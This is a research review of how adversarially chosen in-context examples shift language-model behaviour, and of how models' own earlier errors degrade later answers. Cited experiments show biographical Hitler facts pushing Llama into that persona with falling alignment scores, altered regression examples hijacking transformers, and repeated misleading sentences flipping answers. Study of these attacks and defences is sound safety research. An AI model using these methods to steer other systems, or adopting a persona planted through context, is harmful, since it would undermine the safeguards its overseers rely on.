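He et al. compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other language models and two people. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.88, though each person rated no more than 20 problems. This agreement shows that the ratings are not arbitrary, but later steps could still have influenced them, because the other judges followed the same procedure. Recording each rating before showing the judge the next step would remove that influence.

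## Experiments with adversarially chosen examples

Suppose training has given some behaviour prior odds of one to a million, and each example of it in the context doubles those odds. Twenty examples bring the behaviour to about even odds, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. If someone picks examples that each multiply the odds by ten, six are enough.

The calculation is Bayes' rule in logarithms:

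$$\log_2(\text{odds after } n \text{ examples}) = \log_2(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{p(x_i \mid h)}{p(x_i \mid \text{not } h)} .$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis that the context calls for the behaviour, and $x_i$ is example $i$. The prior contributes about −20 bits, and each example that doubles the odds adds one bit. The probability of $h$ stays low for many examples and then rises quickly, from 0.1% after 10 examples to 12% after 17 and 89% after 23. If the prior odds were a thousand times lower, the rise would come only ten examples later, or three if each example multiplied the odds by ten.

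These updates are all correct if the examples are drawn at random. By Ville's inequality, if $h$ is false, random examples have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever raising its odds a millionfold. But a person can search for examples that favor $h$. If one example in twenty multiplies the odds by ten, looking through 120 will turn up about six, which together raise the odds a millionfold. A Bayesian who treats those six as a fair sample makes the same mistake as someone who treats the reviews a seller has picked as typical. More accurate inference doesn't help if the prior leaves out selection, because a learner that updates more on each random example also updates more on each selected one.

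### How evidence accumulates in trained models

In small networks, evidence can add up much as the formula predicts. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses a family of tasks in which the experimenter controls how informative each demonstration is. Five transformers trained on these tasks made far fewer errors as demonstrations accumulated and identified the task sooner when each demonstration was more informative.

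In language models, later examples seem to count for less. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studies a model that reads a walk through an unfamiliar graph and must work out which steps are possible. Successive steps of a walk overlap in what they reveal, so the paper lets evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps $N$:

$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad N^{*} = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

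Here $b$ is the log prior odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) measures how fast returns diminish, and $N^*$ is the turning point, where the odds are even. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to the simple arithmetic above. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the turning point moves from 20 examples to about 72 if the first example doubles the odds, and from 6 to about 13 if it multiplies them by ten. Diminishing returns therefore make a low prior more protective, but careful selection still removes the need for most of the examples.

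Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted the same kind of curve to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the style of a particular personality, and also steered it by adding a vector to its internal activations. Steering shifted the learning curve sideways, as a change in the prior would. Across five personalities, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98. The held-out data differed from the fitted data in steering strength, so this result does not show that the formula can predict behaviour in longer contexts than those it was fitted to.

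### A Bayesian scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how performance changes with the amount of some resource, which here is the number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive one from Bayes' rule. After $n$ examples of a task, the expected probability of the next example is

$$w_n P^{+} + (1-w_n)\,P^{-}, \qquad \text{where } \frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{\rho^{+}}{\rho^{-}}\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{Kn} .$$

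- $w_n$ is the posterior probability of the demonstrated task after $n$ examples.
- $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, and $\rho^-$ is the prior of the alternatives.
- $P^+$ is the probability that the demonstrated task gives to one of its own examples, and $P^-$ is the probability that the alternatives give to it.
- $K$ is the efficiency of in-context learning, meaning how many Bayesian updates one example is worth.

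The law is a posterior predictive with two hypotheses. Each example multiplies the odds of the demonstrated task by $(P^+/P^-)^{K}$. With $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.09$, $K = 1$ and prior odds of one to a million, the predicted probability is 0.10 after four examples, 0.50 after six and 0.89 after eight.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers they had trained on a toy corpus with five latent tasks, like the kind Xie and colleagues had used. They compared it with a logistic curve and two power laws, none of which comes from Bayes' rule. They then fitted all four laws to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on six datasets. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average observed probability.

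| Law | Toy models, fitted to the whole curve | Toy models, predicted from the first 5% | Language models, fitted to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8 | 4.9 | 16.3 |
| Logistic | 2.7 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Power | 2.7 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power | 2.7 | 11.4 | 16.4 |

The Bayesian law is best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but this advantage is fragile. Given the first 10%, the ordinary power law did slightly better on average (4.2% error against 4.4%). The Bayesian law in the table is also a simplified version that forces some parameters to be equal. The version closest to the theorem, with all parameters free, had an 18% error when predicting from the first 5%, worse than any of the rivals.

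On language models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues report no test of extrapolation for these models. The fit also varied greatly between datasets. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the error was below 2% on three sets of personality questions. On requests that models should refuse, the error ranged from 19% to 121% across the seven models, partly because the average probability on this dataset can be very small. Arora and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference is compatible with how the models behave, but don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian.

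The parameters fitted on the toy corpus, where the truth is known, provide better support. All five tasks were equally common in that corpus, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. Longer examples, which carry more information, led to a higher $K$.

The derivation assumes that examples are independent draws and, to simplify the formula, that they are all identical. Real examples differ, so $K$ describes an average one. Suppose half of all examples multiply the odds by four, the rest leave them unchanged, and the turning point comes when the odds have risen about a millionfold. This typically takes about 20 random examples. A law fitted to them will therefore predict a turning point near 20, but someone who uses only the informative half will reach it with ten.

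### What alignment training changes

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model had a lower fitted prior for unwanted behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior approached its maximum in both models. They conclude that alignment training lowers the prior probability of an unwanted behaviour without removing the model's ability to relearn it from context. A behaviour that rarely appears in short tests may therefore still appear in a long context.

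Their toy models support this conclusion only for light training. When they trained a model further on one of its five tasks, a small amount of training changed the priors strongly but left the model's knowledge of the other tasks mostly intact. More training reduced that knowledge too, though larger models needed more of it before the knowledge disappeared. Training on preferences between pairs of outputs changed the model's knowledge more broadly, and even weakened its knowledge of the favoured task.

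The difference between the two Llama models is hard to attribute entirely to the prior, because other fitted parameters also changed. On the three personality datasets, the tuned model's fitted $K$ was less than half that of the original, while its fitted $P^+$ rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1. The strength of the evidence depends on both, so these changes may partly cancel. Non-Bayesian curves also fit equally well, so the fitted "prior" describes the model only to the extent that the law defining it does.

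### Persona shifts from harmless facts

Selected examples can change a model's behaviour even if each one is true and harmless. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions with first-person answers. The answers contained biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, and none of these facts was a political or moral statement. The researchers then asked the model for details such as the speaker's name and parents, and asked it unrelated questions in separate conversations.

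The share of answers that matched Hitler's identity rose along an S-shaped curve, with the turning point near six facts, and reached almost 100% by fifteen. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how well-aligned the model's answers to five unrelated questions were, and the average fell from 92 to 53 out of 100 after about ten facts. These five questions were unusually sensitive to the added facts. On a broader set of 38, the average fell from 91 to 74.

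The position of the turning point depends on both how unlikely the persona was at the start and how much each fact raises its odds, so the position alone is not enough to infer the starting odds. Six facts reach even odds from 1 to 1,000,000 if each multiplies the odds by ten, and from 1 to 64 if each doubles them. The two cases differ in the steepness of the curve. With tenfold facts, the probability rises from 9% to 91% between the fifth fact and the seventh, while with doubling facts a similar rise takes from the third to the ninth. The belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues fits the curve well, but a sigmoid is weak evidence for Bayesian updating, because the logistic curve that Arora and colleagues tested has the same shape.

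It is reasonable to infer from such facts who is speaking, but the model then answers new questions as that speaker. A historian could make the same inference without adopting Hitler's opinions.

Susceptibility depended on the model and the persona. Qwen3-Next 80B shifted more slowly than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three. GPT-4.1 took on Hitler's identity in about 90% of answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no shift, even with 90 items. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts must point to a character who is well represented in the training text. In Bayesian terms, more evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that the model does not have.

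Evidence against a persona can partly undo it. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of facts, then filled its context with normal assistant answers. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes of fine-tuning but only 14% after five, as one would expect if each pass moved the prior further.

Models can also keep evidence from different sources apart. When the facts about Hitler carried a formatting marker and an equal number of normal answers did not, Llama adopted the persona mainly for questions with the marker. This is sensible if examples are exchangeable within each group but not between groups. Counter-evidence then has to be in the same group as the evidence it counters. In a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to show the persona only with the marker, marked normal answers cut the share of answers showing the persona from 60% to 0%, while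 with unmarked ones the share was 72%. Berczi and colleagues interpret this increase as reinforcement, but with about 100 answers per condition it could be chance.

### Altered examples in regression

The persona experiments used plausible examples, not the worst possible ones. In regression, an experimenter knows the correct answer and can search directly for the worst case. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on lists of 40 examples in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024). Each example has 20 input numbers $x_i$ and a label $y_i = w^\top x_i$, where $w$ is a hidden weight vector that changes from list to list. An adversary alters a few examples to make the model give a chosen wrong answer for a new input.

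They prove that one altered example is enough to control a single-layer linear transformer, which is a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear step in its attention. Such a network effectively takes one step of gradient descent on the examples, so its prediction has the form

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top}\,\Gamma\, x_{\text{query}} ,$$

where $M$ is the number of examples, $x_{\text{query}}$ is the new input and training determines the matrix $\Gamma$. The prediction is a straight-line function of each label, so changing one label by the right amount produces any answer. The adversary can instead keep the label and change the inputs. The altered value may be far outside the normal range, but the network has no step that detects and removes outliers. Ordinary least squares, the standard textbook method, has the same weakness.

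The examples contain enough information to resist the adversary. The labels have no noise, so the true rule fits every unaltered example. Barring a freak coincidence, a false rule fits at most 19 of the unaltered examples, plus all the altered ones. With $k$ altered examples, the true rule therefore fits $40-k$ and a false one at most $19+k$. Choosing the rule that fits the most examples would give the right answer for any $k$ up to ten, though finding that rule could be very slow. A Bayesian learner certain that every label is exact would give all rules zero probability after one contradictory label, so a robust learner must allow for the possibility that some examples are false.

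Anwar and colleagues then attacked transformers with the more realistic GPT-2 architecture, using the models' gradients to find effective alterations to the examples. Changing the inputs of one example usually brought the prediction close to the adversary's target, while changing only labels generally required altering several examples. Adding layers did not consistently protect the models. Longer contexts made them more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed.

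Attacks transferred well between small transformers with three or six layers, but poorly between larger ones, even when two models differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Attacks designed for the linear transformer increased the errors of the GPT-2-style models without producing the chosen answer. Attacks also transferred poorly between those models and least squares. The larger models had similar accuracy on ordinary lists, but Anwar and colleagues suggest that the poor transfer between them may mean they learned different algorithms. Average-case training leaves room for this, since models that agree on typical contexts can differ on unusual ones.

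### Training on altered examples

In adversarial training, Anwar and colleagues searched at each step for alterations to the examples that would mislead the current model, then trained it to give the correct answer anyway. In this task, models trained on attacks that altered three examples also became much more robust to larger attacks that altered seven.

Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an ordinary model protected it about as well as 500,000 steps from scratch. Training against altered labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean lists, while training against altered inputs reduced it very little. Models trained on altered labels became only modestly more robust to altered inputs, and vice versa. The experiments tested protection against particular search methods, and a better search might find alterations that still work.

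### True but misleading examples

An adversary may not need false examples. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with GPT-2 models. When asked to complete a sentence about the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport, the models correctly answer "tennis". If the context first repeats that he is not good at basketball, they eventually answer "basketball". The change took 2 repetitions for the 12-layer model, 8 for the 24-layer model and 11 for the 36-layer model. The models probably responded to the repeated word. A sensible Bayesian would not respond this way, because the statement is evidence against basketball and repeating it adds no information.

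To explain the effect of depth, Li and colleagues analyse a classification task for linear transformers. The context contains $N$ copies of one example that is very similar to the new input but has the opposite, correct label. A network with $L$ layers acts like $L$ steps of gradient descent, starting from what it learned in training. Under some conditions, they prove an upper bound on its error rate:

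$$\text{error} \;\le\; c_1 - c_2\left(1-\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)\right)^{L} .$$

$d$ is the number of input features, $n$ is the number of examples in each training context, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. $\tilde\Theta$ means "proportional to, apart from logarithmic factors". More copies of the misleading example raise the bound, while more layers and longer training contexts lower it. A deeper network takes smaller steps, so repeated copies move it less far from its starting point. In the paper's experiments with trained linear transformers, deeper networks and those trained on longer contexts did lose accuracy more slowly, although accuracy eventually fell towards 50%.

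However, the bound explains little of the difference between the GPT-2 models. If we ignore the hidden factors and set $Nd/n$ to 0.5, the term raised to the power $L$ is 0.600 with 12 layers and 0.604 with 36, and it cannot exceed 0.607 at any depth. Doubling the length of the training contexts would raise it to about 0.78. The three GPT-2 models also differ in total parameter count, which may matter more than depth.

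Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth. This is compatible with the result from Li and colleagues, who gave every network the same kind of misleading example, whereas Anwar and colleagues searched for new alterations against each network. A deeper network can resist a fixed attack better and still have weaknesses that a search will find.

### Optimal robustness and its cost in accuracy

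*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) gives the clearest account, with a proof, of what a model loses by becoming robust. Unlike in the regression experiments, the demonstrations are all clean and the adversary slightly alters only the new input. The data form two Gaussian clusters centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance $\Sigma$. Each task rotates the clusters randomly, and the model must learn the rotation from the demonstrations.

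In unrotated coordinates, the best classifier for clean inputs weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Against an adversary who can move the input by a distance of up to $\delta$, the best weights are

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \tau\,\lVert(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\rVert = \delta .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A larger $\tau$ reduces reliance on features that are precise but weak, which an adversary can easily reverse. For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.001. The clean classifier weights them 1 to 100 and is right 99.95% of the time on clean inputs. An adversary who can move the input by 0.51 reduces its accuracy to almost zero. The best robust classifier, with $\tau = 1$, weights them about 5 to 1. It is right 69% of the time under the same attack, but its accuracy on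 clean inputs is only 85%.

Kumano proves that a linear transformer with enough layers learns this robust classifier through adversarial training. On a new task, its error under attack exceeds the best possible error by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$, where $T$ is the number of training tasks and $N$ the number of demonstrations. Ordinary training leaves a gap even with unlimited data, unless all the directions that carry the signal have the same variance. The proof requires at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among those directions.

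In simulations with 1,000 demonstrations, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 45.1% to 77.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0%. Six-layer transformers with standard attention showed the same trade-off on image classes absent from their training data. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. "Optimal" means that no classifier could do better against this adversary, so an optimal classifier may still make many errors. Robust prediction can also need more demonstrations. Kumano gives a case where one demonstration is enough to come within a fixed distance of the best clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

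### From toy models to language models

The toy results show that a transformer can learn well from ordinary examples and still be easy to mislead, and that training can reduce this weakness. They do not provide figures for language models. The regression networks learned one family of tasks from clean lists, so their training never taught them to discount an example. Language models are trained on text that includes falsehoods, so they may already have some defences, but an adversary also has many more latent tasks to target.

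The attacks also differ, because an adversary in regression can change an input by any amount, including to values no honest example would have. Text consists of separate tokens, so an adversary who needs believable sentences has fewer options. Kumano's theorem applies to language models even less directly, because it assumes clean demonstrations and a family of tasks that all share the same mean and covariance before rotation. The closest language-model counterpart to adversarial training is training on contexts with planted errors, which requires its own experiments.

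The experiments on language models measure real behaviour, but with examples that nobody optimised against the model, so an adversary might need fewer than six facts to shift Llama's persona. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem how many malicious examples it takes to force a given error rate in a GPT-style model. It also warns that safety arguments based on average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force rare, unsafe states. This warning applies to safety arguments that rely on a scaling law fitted to randomly chosen examples.

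## Experiments that edit the model's own past answers

An agent may make more mistakes at its hundredth step than at its first because the context is longer, because the later steps are harder, or because the context contains its own earlier mistakes. Records of ordinary runs cannot separate these causes. Runs with an early error may well contain more late errors, but a hard task would produce both. An experimenter can isolate the effect of earlier mistakes by editing the model's past answers to change the share that are wrong, while keeping the task and context length the same. Any difference in the model's next answer then comes from that change.

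### The constant-error baseline

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model whose errors do not depend on the past. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes $H$ steps without error with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} .$$

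The horizon length is $H_s$ rounded up, which is the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$. For $s = 1/2$, a step accuracy $p$ of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so a small improvement on short tasks can mean a much larger one on long tasks.

The formula does not hold when the error rate rises. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points per step, the horizon is 37 steps instead of 69. Self-conditioning, a rise caused by the model's own earlier errors, starts only after the first error, so it cannot shorten a horizon based on flawless runs. Suppose a model errs in 1% of steps until its first mistake and in 10% of steps afterwards. Its horizon is still 69 steps, but it makes an average of 4.3 errors in 100 steps instead of the one expected at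 a constant 1%. Self-conditioning matters most for tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, because their outcome depends on how many more follow.

### A running sum with an edited history

Sinha and colleagues give the model a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one or more words, and the model adds their values to a running total and replies with the result. If the first turn names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If the next turn names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and the whole plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps. In separate tests, models almost never failed to look up a value or add two numbers correctly.

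With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families almost always got the first turn right. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later answer count as an error.

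When the history was fully correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 because of the history's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But scale did not eliminate self-conditioning, since these three models also became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose.

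Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same source, because in both the model produces the most likely continuation of its context. A larger model is better at this, so it is also better at continuing a record full of mistakes. As in the earlier example of the careless author, a model can reasonably infer that more mistakes will follow such a record, but making them is harmful.

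To see whether self-conditioning happens outside the laboratory task, the researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are weaker evidence than the running-sum results because nobody edited the agents' histories, so a hard task could explain both the first mistake and its repetition.

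### Self-checks, shorter windows and thinking

One remedy is to ask the model to check its previous total before each new turn and recompute it if necessary. For Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning, this raised accuracy in the early turns, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before each answer, gained almost no accuracy and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

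A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, worked better. In tests with Gemma3-12B, smaller windows gave longer runs of correct answers. The running sum suits this method unusually well, because the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word. A coding agent with such a window could lose the user's request or the record of which files it had changed. The window also shortens the context, so this test alone does not show how much of the gain came from removing errors.

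Thinking had the largest effect. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of wrong answers in the history, even when every past answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Or the models may work out each turn afresh because the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models did not refer to their earlier answers in the reasoning that the researchers inspected, which fits the second explanation, but the experiment did not vary the training and the deletion of reasoning separately.

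Gemma3 models without such training still self-conditioned, even when prompted to reason step by step. This comparison is less clean, because the models stopped reasoning when the history contained only answers. The history therefore had to include reasoning, and changing only the final answers would have made them contradict it. The researchers instead used a program to generate flawed reasoning, and each error had to be placed in either the look-up or the addition.

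### Which part of the work fails

A wrong total does not show whether the model misread the dictionary, added wrongly or lost its place. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026), Serval scored such components separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, copy its code in capitals and add two integers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. The model's answers stayed in the history, right or wrong. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

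The model made no numbering errors in 16,000 steps, and its error rate for copying and adding showed no clear rise, but it got worse at recognizing duplicates. On one machine, the chance per step of a first duplicate error rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Part of this rise came from harder repeats, because a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier can be repeated only late in a run. The model did not miss a larger share of repeats 5 or 40 steps apart late in a run than it did early. The rest of the rise came from false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate. It made one false alarm before step 200 and 39 after it, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse with new ones.

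Earlier errors could have contributed too, so Serval repeated the analysis using only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The rate of duplicate errors still rose more than tenfold on both machines, from about 0.1% to just over 1%. Each late figure is based on only five errors, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data. Still, the result suggests that a model can become less reliable late in a task even when its history contains no mistakes. In records of ordinary runs, this decline would be easy to confuse with self-conditioning.

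The numbering was also fragile, despite its perfect score. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine and rarely recovered. In another experiment, without the irrelevant text, Serval added 10 to the model's count once, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

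This damage differs from the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, which raises the rate of new errors. After the edit, the model kept correctly adding one to a wrong number, so it made no new mistakes by their measure of turn accuracy. The wrong value persisted, which the task encouraged by asking the model to continue its count. An agent could have both problems at once, for example if it carried a wrong file name from step to step and also made more new errors in everything else.

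Repeating the correct value helps with the first problem, but stating it once may not be enough. In runs with the irrelevant text, Serval gave a single reminder after the first counting error. Of the 15 runs that had such an error, five never returned to the correct count, four returned but later lost it, four stayed correct to the end, one recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge. The repeated reminder prevented counting errors in all 20 runs, but it came from an experimenter who always knew the right count. A deployed agent would need a reliable record of its own, such as a counter kept by ordinary software.

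### Conversations without the model's earlier replies

Running sums and ledgers are artificial tasks, but models also do worse when an ordinary request arrives in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into short parts. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs per hour, that he needs 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored an average of 39% lower when the parts arrived over several turns than when the whole instruction arrived at once. Their scores fell by only about 5% when all the parts arrived as a list in one message.

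Performance dropped mostly because the models became less reliable. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times per model. The score on the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

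One of the tests comes close to isolating the effect of the conversation history. After the conversation, the simulated user repeated all the parts in a single final message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list without any earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own replies, the user's scattered messages and the extra length.

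In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute that the models are unreliable and argue instead that models misjudge what users intend when a request is incomplete. If misjudged intent were the whole explanation, removing the model's earlier replies should not help much.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, after first repeating the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.14, Grok 4.5 by 0.16 and the older GPT-4o by 0.19, so the newer models still have the problem in a milder form. Training can narrow the gap. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), it brought small models to 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

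The researchers then replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovers only about a seventh of the average loss. The model's own replies are therefore one cause among several, and the misunderstandings that Liu and colleagues describe could account for much of the rest. In a smaller sample, filler of the same length as the original replies had the same effect as the single word, which suggests that the content of the replies, not their length, lowered the score.

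The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.22 on tasks where the model calls software functions but lowered them by 0.13 on programming, where an earlier reply may contain useful code. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it is run again.

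Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had lowered the score and replaced one of the model's replies at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement helped. Some of these improvements would occur by chance, because each conversation had about six attempts. To account for this, the researchers reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B with and without the edit, and the edit raised the average score by 0.085. A single reply can therefore lower the score, though probably in fewer than 64% of such conversations.

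Real conversations depend less on the model's past replies than these simulations do. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36% of later user messages in their sample made sense on their own. When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, GPT-5 often judged the new answers to be as good as those produced with the full history. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality slightly. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method when its old reply was in the context, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

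A second model flagged such carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and found no carry-over in any case. This result is not very impressive, because unrelated text leaves the model little to carry over. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as though it had written it.

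The clearest evidence on mechanism comes from conversations about video, where the model can recheck the evidence at any time. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to identify something in a video, such as an object, from a set of true clues. Compared with their accuracy when the clues were in ordinary prose, the models kept 97% when the clues were in a single list but 75% when they came one per turn, although the same 24 frames stayed in the context throughout. In six models studied further, deleting the earlier replies raised accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. Planting a wrong answer in those replies lowered accuracy by 2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 29 points for the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

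Suresh and colleagues also greyed out the frames that contained the evidence, and compared the accuracy with that after greying out the same number of other frames. The difference shows how much an answer depends on the evidence. Averaged over seven models, the difference was 15.0 points when the clues came together, 5.7 when they came over several turns, and 13.7 when the researchers deleted the model's earlier replies. Accuracy was already lower in the conversations and so had less room to fall, which may explain part of the change. The rest of the change suggests that models rely on what they have already written instead of looking at the frames again.

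A model's own history does not always harm its later answers. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models that read either their own earlier radio messages or the correct ones. With light prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results. With one very detailed prompt, the quality of the models' messages fell within ten turns and never recovered when they read their own history. In one run, the model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handover, which it handled properly when given the correct history.

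### Does thinking solve the problem?

The claim that thinking fixes self-conditioning is based on the running-sum task, where a thinking model loses little by ignoring its old totals. Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test. They gave reasoning models difficult problems with one or two complete but wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

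| Model | No draft (%) | One wrong draft (%) | Two wrong drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost a few points here and almost nothing on some other problem sets. Qwen3-32B lost 24 points, although it belongs to the same family of thinking models that had been unaffected by wrong totals. Its reinforcement learning was the same in both cases, so that training alone cannot explain why the wrong totals had no effect. A more likely explanation is that the history left out the old reasoning. A bare wrong total gives the model nothing to build on, whereas a complete wrong solution contains a plausible argument. The two tasks also differ greatly in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

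Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. When GPT-OSS-20B had itself judged the draft to be wrong, it solved 28.5% of a set of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.9% with no draft. Nemotron models did much better in such cases and sometimes exceeded their accuracy without a draft. To see what the models took from the drafts, Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because a program can compare the structure of different attempts. Attempts made after seeing a wrong draft resembled it more closely than attempts made without it.

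A long context can also reduce how much a model thinks. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that additional context made models less likely to start checking their own work. Inserting an instruction to check everything again recovered part of the loss, but the instruction worked better without the extra context.

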